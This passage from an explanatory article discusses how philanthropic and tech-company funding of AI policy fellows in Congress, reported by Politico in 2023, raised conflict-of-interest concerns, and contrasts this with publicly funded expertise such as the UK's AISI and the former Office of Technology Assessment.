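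That concern led to a public dispute in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics objected that a billionaire's foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was supplying staff to the people who would regulate those companies. They also feared the fellows would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing and towards distant catastrophes. In December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through AAAS, so the problem extended beyond one donor and one view of AI.

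Neither report proved that a fellow had changed a bill to suit a funder. A fellow answers to the senator, who can ignore the advice, and a programme can keep donors out of decisions about whom it selects and where they work. Even without giving instructions, donors may still affect the advice through the kind of person a programme recruits. A government relations specialist who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal thought such coverage had also made it riskier for prominent donors to support policy work in Washington, but did not know whether it had affected CAIP.

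Fellowships therefore keep research organisations out of policy work, but the people who fund research still fund policy work too. Public money would address this overlap more directly. The British government pays AISI's experts, and Congress once had its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment. Since Congress closed that office, foundations and technology companies have paid for some of the expertise its members still need.
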